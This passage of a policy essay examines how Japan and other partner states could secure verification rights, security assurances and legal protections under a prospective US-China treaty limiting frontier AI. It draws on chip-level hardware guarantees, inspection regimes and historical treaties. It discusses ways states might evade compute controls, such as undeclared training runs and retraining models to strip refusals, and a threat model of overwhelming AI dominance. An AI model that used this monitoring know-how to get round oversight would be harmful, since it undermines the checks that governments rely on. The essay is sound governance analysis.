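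Ansari concludes that the methods most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. This is a serious problem for rivals that must prove compliance without revealing secrets. But a partner that mainly wants early warning can already learn a fair amount from customs records, electricity data and inspectors.

### Guarantees built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. All data going in or out would pass through the second processor, which could certify, without revealing anything else about a model, that it took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The owner might have to install approved software every three months or so to keep the chip running, which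 would let whoever approved the software decide what the chip could do.

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), considers how such devices could support "balance of power guarantees", which would stop any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. Governments could cap the FLOP used in training, the total computing power in each country's data centres, or the measured abilities of models. They could also require leading developers to share their models, or give each other a veto over new training and deployment.

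A cap on total computing power would probably help Japan most, because it would limit how many copies of existing models China could run. Checking compliance wouldn't require special chips, since tracking ordinary chips from the factory would be enough. But equal caps for the United States and China would not create a balance within the region. If each could keep ten million chips, Japan would still face China's ten million.

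In the simplest form of mutual veto, each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that went beyond existing models or large new deployments. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use the veto regularly. They see it as a way for states that are behind to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

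### Whether partners would share the veto

Partner states might get a share of the veto over new rules, but probably a small one. Aarne and Petrie expect a few major states or blocs to hold the power of approval, and suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Japan might then need Indonesia's agreement to block a rule.

Weighted votes are another possibility. For example, a change could require eight of ten votes, with the United States and China holding three each and four partner states holding one each. Either leading power could block the change alone, and any three partners could block it together. Partners probably could not hope for more than that.

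The rules for renewing approvals could weaken even this. Because approvals expire, every chip might stop if the approvers disagree, so negotiators must decide what happens in that case. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. If the three approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of partners, the two leading powers could keep extending an outdated cap for as long as they liked.

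The partners' power would also depend on how many licences each chip needed. If each chip needed one from every bloc, the partners could shut down Chinese data centres, but China could also shut down Japanese ones. If a licence from any one bloc were enough, as Aarne and Petrie suggest to prevent abuse, Japan's bloc could keep Japanese chips running when Washington or Beijing wanted them off, but it could not shut down Chinese ones.

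China would surely reject the first version, and Japan might too. Aarne and Petrie also consider applying the veto only to chips used for AI research. Governments might accept this narrower veto more easily, but it would do little about the models that already threaten Japan.

Partners would also have to trust the device. If the United States and China distrusted each other's designs, each could build its own processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie say that other countries could trust this design as long as they trusted the two blocs not to collude. A partner that fears a private deal between Washington and Beijing would find that condition hard to accept. Its engineers could at least test finished chips at random. If 1,000 chips had been altered, testing one in every thousand chips would give them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of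 the altered ones.

### Targets and secrets

None of these methods reliably reveals whom a model is used against. Aarne and Petrie concede that misuse often depends on what people do with a computation's results, which the chip cannot detect. They doubt that a chip could even detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. Human inspectors would have the same problem with a permitted model, because they would have to read users' instructions to learn what it was doing, and no military would allow that. Inspectors can therefore check promises about training or numbers of chips much better than promises about targets.

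Inspections might also expose secrets. The parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would fit on a portable drive, and a data centre's customer list could be valuable too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but recommends pilot projects first to find ways of inspecting without leaking information. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

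Ansari describes researcher Yonadav Shavit's proposal to check training records on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. A partner state such as Singapore could host the cluster. The method still needs research. The host might not be allowed to see the results, so it should ask for access to them as a condition of hosting.

### A small regional inspectorate

Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia could start by setting up a joint office to inspect data centres on their own territory. They would also ask for the right, under the main agreement, to receive data on chips in China and the United States and to request inspections there. Without these rights, Japan would learn nothing from the office about China, the country it fears most.

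The office would collect monthly figures, as Euratom did. Each member would report how many chips its large sites held, how many had arrived or left, and which foreign companies rented more than a set amount. The office would compare these figures with exporters' records. Even small gaps would matter. If Malaysia had imported 50,000 H100s and could account for only 47,000, the missing 3,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days, at the 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assume. The figures would also help to check whether Malaysia was keeping to a regional ceiling on foreign-controlled computing, if it had agreed to one.

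The largest sites would need resident inspectors, because a banned training run there could take only hours. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so two posts at each of 20 sites would require about 200 inspectors. One inspector on each shift could come from the host country and the other from another member. They could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 1 percent of a site's chips were missing, checking 300 chosen at random from the inventory would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

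China would be unlikely to accept resident Japanese inspectors. Partner states could instead ask for places on the agreement's inspection teams, under rules that let China object to individual inspectors but not to everyone from a particular country.

Members would also need a right to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Under the MIRI draft, China could probably block one on its own territory, because the Council must approve it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Apparently no government has ever requested one under that convention, perhaps because it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The regional office could make requests on behalf of at least two members, so that Japan would not have to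 accuse China alone.

Deadlines would stop the accused government from delaying indefinitely. It might have 24 hours to reply and three days to admit inspectors, who would report to every member within two weeks. Because three days is long enough to finish a banned training run and delete the evidence, operators would have to keep sealed records of power use, network traffic and chip activity for at least 90 days. If a government missed a deadline, members could withhold chip deliveries to the site until inspectors got in.

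The leading powers might accept such an office if it made their rival less likely to cheat. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that decision. A bloc that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 1. If it breaks the agreement, its expected payoff is

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*

Here *W* is the value of winning the AI race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if it doesn't. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Take *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1:

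- if *q* is 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08, so the bloc cheats
- if *q* is 0.6, cheating is worth 0.81, so it complies

Regional inspectors could reduce *q* by detecting violations sooner, which would shorten the cheater's head start. The values are guesses, and the model leaves out harm to partner states. But Tokyo can use it to argue from American and Chinese interests, which is more likely to persuade Washington and Beijing than an appeal on Japan's behalf.

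China would probably demand the same right to challenge sites in Japan. Japan should agree, since under the MIRI draft it would have to admit Chinese inspectors anyway.

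## Promises of protection and compensation

Inspectors might be able to tell Japan how many chips a Chinese data centre holds, but rarely whom its models are being used against. If the agreement can't cover that danger, Japan can ask for separate commitments. A *negative assurance* is a promise not to threaten or attack, like those that nuclear powers give to nuclear-weapon-free zones. A *positive assurance* is a promise to help if someone else attacks. Partners can also ask for equipment, money or technology, and for regular talks about their defence.

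### Ukraine's six assurances

Ukraine inherited some 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*. Washington badly wanted to eliminate them, since the Soviet Union had built them to hit American cities. In Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in connection with its joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text, in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), commits the three powers to:

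1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it
3. refrain from economic coercion
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used"
5. not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear power
6. consult with Ukraine if a question arises about these commitments

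Only the fourth clause promises help. An invasion with tanks would not trigger it, and Russia could veto anything the Security Council proposed.

The United States and Britain deliberately kept their commitments to Ukraine weak. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, but they would give only "assurances" because a guarantee implied a commitment to fight, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. American officials told the Ukrainians that Washington would act if Russia broke its word but would not send troops, and nobody discussed what the action would be.

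Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister stayed away. The United States responded that year mainly with sanctions and non-lethal equipment. In the three years to December 2024 it gave well over $100 billion in military and financial aid, which CISAC considers consistent with what American officials had said in 1994. But the memorandum required neither response, so it gave Ukraine little idea of what to expect. Ukraine's foreign minister now says his country "does not trust empty pledges anymore", Euromaidan Press reports.

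Ukraine's compensation was more solid than the promises of protection. The United States paid to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and Russia promised reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads. Ukraine also had oil and gas debts forgiven, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024).

Ukraine probably could not have won better terms by holding out. Washington and London were unwilling to promise more, and Ukrainian officials had concluded that they could not afford to maintain the arsenal. A partner state in AI negotiations may also have to accept less than a guarantee, but it can ask for a better-written assurance. For example, the United States could promise to send a response team within 24 hours of any cyberattack that cuts power to more than 100,000 Japanese households. Because the damage would trigger the response,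 nobody would first have to prove who was responsible or whether the attackers had used AI. The promise should also not depend on a vote in the Executive Council of the MIRI draft treaty, where China would have a veto like Russia's in the Security Council.

### The Gulf states and the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, did not take part in the talks. Their leaders worried that a deal would strengthen Iran in the region, according to *GCC Summit*, an account from the United States Institute of Peace. The deal did not stop Iran from spending the money freed by sanctions relief on Hezbollah in Lebanon and other armed groups.

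In May 2015, two months before negotiators finished the Iran nuclear deal, President Obama invited the Gulf leaders to Camp David. Testimony published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes the purpose as reassuring them and winning their support for the deal. The main promise is in the White House's *U.S.-Gulf Cooperation Council Camp David Joint Statement* (2015). If an external threat to a member's territorial integrity arose, the United States would work with its partners "to determine urgently what action may be appropriate", potentially including military force.

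The statement promises a quick decision without committing to a particular one. It is also poorly suited to what Gulf governments mainly feared, which was that Iran's allies in Syria, Yemen and Lebanon could weaken them without crossing their borders. *More than Keeping Up the Facade*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls the statement an almost ritual restatement of the partnership, but one that contains a clear American commitment.

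In return, the Gulf leaders agreed that a comprehensive, verifiable deal was in their own security interests and that they would consult Washington when planning military action beyond their borders.

The White House's *Annex to U.S.-Gulf Cooperation Council Camp David Joint Statement* (2015) contains more practical help. The United States offered faster arms deliveries and promised to send a team within weeks to work out the details. It also offered technical assistance with a Gulf-wide missile early-warning system, military exercises against cyberattacks and advice on responding to them. At a second summit in Riyadh the following April, the leaders reviewed what they called substantial progress, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement—United States-Gulf Cooperation Council Second Summit Leaders Communique* (2016).

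A harder test came in September 2019, when drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq. The United States blamed Iran and sent troops and air defences, but did not bomb Iran. By then it had left the nuclear deal and had a different president, but the wording would have allowed the same response even in 2015.

### Whether Iran spent the money on its allies

The evidence on the Gulf states' fear is mixed, and much of it comes from opponents of the deal. In *Major beneficiaries of the Iran deal*, Maloney told Congress that the deal would give Iran substantial additional resources. That was a safe forecast, but it doesn't show who would receive those resources.

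According to a statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2017), Iran significantly increased its funding of Hezbollah and Hamas within weeks of the deal's announcement. The timing casts some doubt on this claim, because the main sanctions relief began only in January 2016, six months after the announcement. But Iran might have spent more in anticipation of that relief, or used the smaller sums it had received under an interim deal.

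Later evidence fits the fear better. Iran's draft budget for the year from March 2017 raised defence funds by 39 percent and total spending by 13.9 percent, according to Raphaeli (2016), in *U.S. Money Transferred To Iran Used To Expand Iran's Military Budget*. But this was only a draft, and a defence budget also pays for Iran's own forces. General Joseph Votel, then commander of American forces in the region, said that Iran had made "an enhanced investment in their proxies and partners", as quoted in Arab News' *Iran on fast forward thanks to nuclear deal*. He was well placed to know, but the quotation doesn't attribute the investment to the deal.

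Levitt reports in *The Middle East After the Iran Nuclear Deal* that, before the deal, Iran had been giving Hezbollah about $200 million a year but had cut back over the previous eighteen months because of sanctions and low oil prices. Lack of money did limit Iran's support, but the cuts mostly affected Hezbollah's activities inside Lebanon, which suggests that Iran protected the spending that worried its neighbours most. If so, extra money may have changed the regional wars less than the Gulf states feared.

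American terrorism-related sanctions also stayed in place under the deal (Levitt 2016, *Iran's Support for Terrorism Under the JCPOA*). They made some transfers harder, but couldn't stop Iran from spending new oil revenue at home and sending other money abroad. Iran was fighting to save its ally in Syria and would probably have spent heavily there even without the deal. The deal very likely made regional interventions easier to afford, but nobody has shown how much of the later spending it caused.

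A partner state would have a similar problem proving that an AI agreement had freed Chinese chips for use against it. The state would do better to agree on compensation in advance, based on something inspectors can count. For example, the United States might reserve one chip for Japan's defence for every hundred that Chinese companies had to take off banned training runs, whatever those companies did with them next.

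### Japan and the nuclear Tomahawk

Partners sometimes worry about what their own protector gives up. By mid-1992, the US Navy had removed the nuclear-armed Tomahawk, a cruise missile that ships and submarines could carry near Japan, from its vessels. It kept the missile in storage, partly because Japan and other Asian allies were concerned about losing it altogether, according to *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026).

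In 2009 a congressional commission reported that retiring the missile would greatly worry some Asian allies. That December the Japanese foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, wrote to Washington that his government took no position on keeping the missile. But if the United States retired it, he wanted an explanation of how this would affect Japan's protection and what could make up for the loss. The Obama administration announced the retirement in April 2010. The same year, Japan and the United States began a regular Extended Deterrence Dialogue, in which officials discuss how American forces, including nuclear ones, would defend Japan.

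The sequence suggests that Japan's concern helped produce the dialogue, though the two governments had other reasons to talk, such as North Korea's nuclear tests. Japan got no replacement weapon, but Kuramitsu reports that the United States now plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on submarines by around 2034, more than twenty years after the old one left storage in 2013.

Okada's request is a good precedent for AI because he asked about the protection rather than the weapon. An agreement might require the United States to stop training the model that American teams would use to defend Japanese networks. Japan could ask which model would replace it, how many chips would be available in a crisis, and who could authorize their release. A dialogue can't force Washington to give good answers, but officials who meet twice a year would notice if the answers got worse.

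### Help that would be useful against AI

The Camp David annex suggests what AI defence assistance might contain. The most obvious item is early access to models that find weaknesses in software. The short end of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate is that open-weight models take 120 days to catch up on cyber tasks. If that is right, a Japanese power company that gets access on the first day has 120 days to repair its software before anyone can download a similar model. If it gets access 90 days late, it has only 30 days to make those repairs.

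It would also need chips to run the model. If an agreement freed 50,000 Chinese chips, the one-in-a-hundred rule would give Japan 500. At the speeds estimated earlier for DeepSeek-R1, each chip processes about 1,350 tokens a second. Suppose that the software behind Japan's power grid has 50 million lines, or 500 million tokens, and that the model has to process 1,000 tokens for each one in order to search thoroughly:

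- 500 million × 1,000 ÷ (500 × 1,350) ≈ 740,000 seconds, or about nine days

The assumptions are rough, but the result suggests computing power would not be the main limit. Engineers would take much longer to test and install the repairs, especially on equipment that has to keep running. Japan should therefore ask for engineers as well as chips.

Joint incident response would provide some of these protections. American and Japanese teams could practise together every year and agree beforehand who may enter a damaged network and who pays. The annex included promises of exercises and shared expertise for the Gulf states, but no deadline for help in a real attack.

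Hardening infrastructure would help even if the other measures failed. Power companies could keep manual controls, separate their control systems from the internet and store spare transformers, since replacing one can take two years or more. This work is expensive, but the US government could not withdraw these protections later, whereas Japan could lose access to an American model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

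### A rule against evasion that catches allies

An AI agreement could block some of this help. In the talks on the second SALT treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to ban transfers of restricted weapons and technology to other states. The ban would have threatened Britain's US-supplied submarine missiles and European hopes of acquiring cruise missiles.

The Carter administration refused a transfer ban but accepted a *non-circumvention clause*. In Article XII of the treaty, signed in June 1979, each side promised not to evade the treaty's limits "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". NATO allies feared that Moscow would read this clause as the ban it had failed to get. Washington told them that it would continue existing cooperation and judge future requests case by case.

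In July 1980 the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles, although the treaty limited weapons of that class. The clause evidently did not stop the sale, but this is a weak test because the Senate never approved the treaty. Washington's assurance to its allies was also only its own interpretation, which Moscow could have disputed.

China would have good reason to ask for a similar clause on AI. Otherwise an American company could move a banned training run to a Japanese subsidiary, or Washington could give Tokyo a powerful model and let Japanese engineers train it further. But a broad ban on transfers would also cover the model that protects a Japanese hospital. An exemption in the treaty might read:

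> Helping another state protect civilian systems against cyberattack is not circumvention, provided that:
>
> 1. the agreement allows the supplier to run the model itself;
> 2. the supplier does not help anyone train a model above the cap;
> 3. the model's parameters stay with the supplier or in a monitored facility;
> 4. users test only systems that they own or have permission to test; and
> 5. the supplier reports which state it is helping and how many chips this takes, but not the weaknesses it finds.

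The fifth condition would be essential under the MIRI draft, whose inspection agency passes what it learns to both leading powers. Without that condition, an American report on the Japanese grid could give Beijing a list of ways to break in.

The fourth is the hardest to enforce, because attackers can use the same weaknesses that a model finds for defenders. The supplier could keep records of requests and ask for proof of ownership, but a user could copy someone else's software and claim to own it. China would also gain the right to help its partners, possibly including North Korea. Japan might still accept the exchange, because under a ban China could give such help secretly, while American companies would probably obey.

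### Chips for members only

Some proposals would make access to chips depend on membership. Belfield calls one of them a Secure Chips Agreement. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. The scheme would develop in four stages:

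1. Give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies.
2. Hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip goes missing, and audit the registry at random.
3. Build security features into the chips, such as location checks.
4. Withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The threat would work because chips age quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. The rules would also affect few ordinary buyers, since about one in 400,000 chips is of this kind. Belfield concedes that states may resent being divided into those that can have advanced AI and those that can't, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large importers, might object.

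The plan is better for a compliant partner than today's American controls in one respect, because the partner would know what it had to do to get chips. But the plan only permits exports and doesn't oblige anyone to sell. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further, because members promise to facilitate exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology. A similar article on AI could entitle compliant members to buy enough chips for their hospitals, power companies and cyber defence.

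Partners should also examine who judges compliance. Belfield thought in 2024 that the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. If the United States and China ran it together, China might be able to stop chip deliveries to Japan by disputing a Japanese report. The rules could prevent this by letting deliveries continue until a majority of members found a violation.

Another of Belfield's ideas, that manufacturers limit how fast chips exchange data with one another, might help states that can't join the treaty. The limit would make it hard to combine thousands of chips for training but leave them useful for running smaller models. Taiwan, which China would not accept as a member, could import these chips for defence even if the treaty restricted chips without the limit. Small groups of chips would still have to be able to work together, because a model the size of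 DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit on a single chip.

### Why a much stronger state is hard to believe

All these commitments depend on the leading power continuing to honour them, which becomes more doubtful if its AI gives it an enormous advantage over everyone else. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case in which the United States could impose its will on any other country indefinitely. They ask how it could convince its adversaries beforehand that it would not use this power to destroy them as independent states. They accept that such an advantage may never be possible, but think fear of it could still cause a war.

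Their analysis covers adversaries, but much of it applies to partners too. Promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, a government that keeps its word today because it needs trading partners may not need them once it has more power. Second, governments change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more aggressive once domination looks easy.

A simple version of their model shows why expensive gestures may not help. Suppose that an aggressive state would gain *V* = 100 by overriding its neighbours and 0 by leaving them alone. If breaking its promise costs it *m* in lost reputation, it compares:

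- overriding them: *V* − *m*
- holding back: 0

With a penalty of *m* = 30, the state still gains 70 by breaking the promise, so it does. Only a penalty of at least 100 would deter it. If the state instead spends the 30 in advance, whatever it does later, it ends up with 70 if it breaks the promise and −30 if it keeps it. The difference is still 100, so spending in advance does not reduce its incentive to break the promise. An aggressive state would be willing to spend the 30 to look harmless until it was ready.

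Japan could infer little about how a future American government will behave from defence assistance, such as American money for the Japanese grid, because a calculating government might pay it too. But the assistance would still make the grid harder for anyone to attack.

In the full model, the strong state wants to reassure its adversary because the adversary might otherwise start a war. Japan isn't going to attack the United States, so Washington has less reason to make a costly commitment to Tokyo than to Beijing. Japan would have to rely on its ability to withhold supplies or inspections. But an ally that already trusts Washington needs less reassurance.

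### What outsiders could check

Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, and also discuss some that would need major technical advances. The table shows roughly what a state such as Japan could check about each:

| Measure | What Japan could check | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated promises by officials | Whether they stay consistent | What officials will want once they have the power |
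| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The published rules, and how released models behave | Secret models and retrained copies |
| Hardware that blocks dangerous abilities | Chips with the device, once it exists | Weapons that come out of ordinary research |
| Leaders with a record of restraint | Their past decisions | Their successors |
| Rules for government use of AI | The written rules | Daily use, unless auditors get in |
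| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | The law | The programmes |
| More congressional control over attacks | The law | Covert operations |
| Valuable assets held abroad | Almost everything, if Japan is the host | Whether losing them would hurt enough |
| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | The weapons that inspectors may examine | Whether others lack the restriction |
| Automatic shutdown of key systems after a first strike | The shutdown device, with very intrusive access | Whether replacements exist without it |

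A *model specification* is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. The developer could use it to require the model to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Japan could test public models for this refusal, but anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to remove the refusal. Japan would also have to know that no secret model existed, which would require a nearly full count of American chips.

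Changes in the law would be easy to see but also fairly easy to get around. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition, since it could take a few hours and involve no soldiers. Presidents can also limit reports of some covert operations to eight members of Congress.

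Assets held abroad are the easiest to check. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country, use them over a network and lose them if it broke its word. Japan would be an obvious host. But a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back, though the host could try to destroy them first. The penalty would also shrink relative to the American economy as AI made the United States richer. Assets worth $1 trillion equal about 3 percent of annual American output today, but would equal 0.3 percent if the economy grew tenfold.

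Patell and Guest cite the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent for automatic shutdown. Any participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant a permanent member could not use its veto to protect Iran. But the Gulf states could not start the process because they were not participants. A partner in an AI agreement should ask for the right to start such a process itself.

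Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If other governments doubt that total dominance is possible, or that Washington is about to achieve it, modest reassurance may be enough, and it might need to last only until those governments catch up. Partner states are in roughly this position today, so several weak measures together could be worth having.

A promise to defend Japan with powerful AI may frighten China. Patell and Guest observe that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as defending another country, and that it could justify crushing an adversary in the same way. Japan could reduce this problem by asking mainly for help inside its own networks, such as repairing software, restoring power and expelling intruders. China would have much less to fear from this help than from a promise to strike back.

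## Whether a protection outlasts the bargain

If an agreement between the United States and China collapsed, both countries would be free to train more capable models, and Japan would need its protections even more. But many protections would end with the agreement. Whether a protection survives depends partly on its legal form and partly on whether the state that leaves still wants to honor it.

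### Rights for states that have not signed

Japan might stay outside the agreement, or the leading powers might not invite it. The default rules for this situation are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Four of its articles, in the text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), deal with outsiders:

- Article 34: a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent.
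- Article 35: an outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intend this and the outsider accepts in writing.
- Article 36: an outsider gains a right if the parties intend to give it one and it assents. Silence normally counts as assent.
- Article 37: the parties need the outsider's consent to change its duties, unless everyone had agreed otherwise. They can revoke its *rights* without consent, unless it can establish that they meant the rights to be irrevocable.

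The last rule is bad for partner states. If Japan had agreed to admit inspectors but had not joined the treaty, the United States and China could not add to that duty without asking Japan. But if they had promised in the treaty not to launch cyberattacks on Japanese hospitals, they could probably delete that promise without consulting Japan.

Japan would also have to show that it had a right in the first place. It benefited from the 1987 missile treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union made their promises to each other, and a benefit alone doesn't give an outsider a legal claim.

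Even an irrevocable right might not outlive the treaty. Article 70 preserves rights that the *parties* acquired before a treaty ended, but it doesn't mention outsiders, so Chinese or American lawyers could argue that Japan's right had ended too. A short article in the AI agreement could settle these questions:

> 1. The parties intend this Article to give rights to every state listed in the Annex, whether or not that state is a party.
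> 2. The parties may not revoke or change these rights without the consent of the state concerned.
> 3. The rights continue for five years after the agreement ends, and any party that withdraws must respect them for five years after it leaves.
> 4. A listed state may use the complaints procedure as if it were a party.

Explicit wording would also help because the United States signed but never ratified the Vienna Convention, although American officials treat much of it as customary law.

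### Who can complain, and what follows

| Form of protection | Who can complain of a breach | What can follow | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article of the treaty, with the partner as a party** | The partner | The treaty's own penalties, or suspension of the partner's duties towards the violator | Amendment, withdrawal or the end of the treaty |
| **Right for a non-party** | The partner, by diplomacy unless the treaty gives it a procedure | A demand to stop and make amends | Revocation, unless the treaty rules it out, and perhaps the end of the treaty |
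| **Protocol** | Parties to the protocol | As for a treaty | Its own exit clause, or the end of the main treaty if the two are linked |
| **Separate treaty with one leading power** | The partner | Suspension or termination | Notice from either side |
| **Political statement** | Anyone, but without a legal claim | Criticism or less cooperation | A change of policy |

A partner that joins the treaty has the clearest right to complain, but the usual legal remedy is of limited use to it. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party specially affected by a serious breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If China shut down Japanese hospitals, Japan could stop admitting Chinese inspectors. The threat of this might make Beijing more cautious, but carrying it out wouldn't prevent further shutdowns.

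The MIRI draft contains stronger remedies. Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern, and the accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the concern, the Executive Council can demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But only parties could use this procedure, and the Council, which would include China, would decide whether there had been a violation.

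Joining would also leave Japan exposed to amendments. By default, the Vienna Convention lets every party help negotiate an amendment and lets a party that rejects the amendment keep to the old terms. Scher and colleagues replace this rule with one that makes amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees. Japan could therefore lose a protection even while the treaty remained in force and everyone complied with it.

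A protocol or separate treaty would avoid that problem but might be easier to abandon. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty must normally leave all of it. If the promise to spare Japanese hospitals were in the main treaty, China could not withdraw from it without also giving up the American training cap. A protocol with its own exit clause would let China drop the promise and keep the cap. But a protocol might also survive the collapse of the main treaty. Negotiators could put the promise in the main text and add a protocol that takes effect if the treaty ends.

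The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan shows the advantage of a separate treaty. Either government can end it with a year's notice, but it doesn't depend on any agreement with Moscow, so it remained in force when the missile treaty ended. A similar treaty on AI could secure American help for Japan, though it would place no duties on China.

### The end of the missile treaty

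In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August. The official reason was that Russia's 9M729 cruise missile broke the treaty's range limit. James Brown argues in RUSI's *Avoiding a Post-INF Missile Crisis in Japan* that China's missiles mattered more. The Diplomat's *The US and Japan After the INF Treaty* suggests that the Russian violation may have been the primary reason and China a secondary one.

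Japan had helped to win the treaty's global scope, but it was not a party, so it had no legal means of stopping the US withdrawal. The Japanese government avoided criticising the decision in public.

American commanders had disagreed about whether they needed the banned missiles. A 2020 article in The Diplomat quotes General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying in 2017 that the military could meet all its requirements under the treaty, since weapons on ships and aircraft could hit the same targets. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called the ban "problematic" because China was free to build such missiles.

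The day after the withdrawal, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he would like to put missiles in Asia, ideally within months. The United States tested a cruise missile that August and a ballistic missile in December. It was reportedly developing a ballistic missile with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 km, which could reach China from Guam, and a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 km. The cruise missile would have to be based much closer to China, and Japan's south-western islands were an obvious site.

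Gen Nakatani, a former Japanese defence minister, hoped that American missiles in Japan would eventually push China into an arms control treaty, as missiles in Europe had pushed Moscow. Brown finds this unrealistic because China would still have far more missiles, most of them on the mainland, where they are harder to destroy than missiles on small islands. Brown also expects fierce opposition in Okinawa, which hosts 70 percent of American bases in Japan. Abe (2020) makes a similar prediction in *Managing the post-INF Treaty Arms Competition in the Asia-Pacific Region*. Local resistance had just helped to defeat a plan for two missile-defence sites, even though those weapons were purely defensive.

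The end of the treaty also revived the possibility of Russian missiles aimed at Japan. Russia promised not to deploy banned missiles first but said it would respond to an American deployment. In April 2020, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies warned that Russia could put such missiles in its Far East, within range of Japan. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer keep to the treaty's limits.

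American missiles arrived much later than Esper had hoped. The US Army took a launcher for missiles of this class to the Philippines in April 2024 and brought one to Japan for an exercise in September 2025. Japan had meanwhile been buying its own long-range missiles, which the treaty had never prevented. It had announced its first plans to buy them in 2018, before the American withdrawal.

Japan lost a legal ban on Russian missiles in Siberia with only six months' warning, though the loss was limited because the treaty had never bound China. Abe, the UN's former senior disarmament official, suggests that Japan, South Korea and Australia take part as associates in any future talks among the United States, Russia and China. This would give them earlier warning of a withdrawal but no power to prevent one.

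### The lapse of the Pacific freeze

The 1922 naval treaty required much longer notice. It was to last at least until the end of 1936 and could end only two years after a party gave notice. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a party did not have to give a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty and its freeze on fortifications in the Pacific ended on the earliest possible date.

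The parties still had to obey the treaty during the two-year notice period. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that this is the general rule, and that it discourages states from leaving a treaty just to break one of its terms. Under this rule, the United States could not lawfully start building a dockyard at Guam or Manila until January 1937, although it knew from December 1934 that the limits on Japan's navy would probably end. The rule probably made little difference because Congress was so reluctant to pay for such work, but a government more eager to prepare would have lost two years.

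An AI agreement could create the same problem. Suppose China gives notice and Japan wants a larger model to defend its networks. If the training cap still applies, Japan can't train one until the notice period ends, when China can also start training. The agreement could instead allow threatened partners some defensive exceptions from the day of the notice. China would object that a model trained for defence can also attack, so the exceptions should probably cover extra chips for running existing models before they cover new training.

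### When to relax an AI limit

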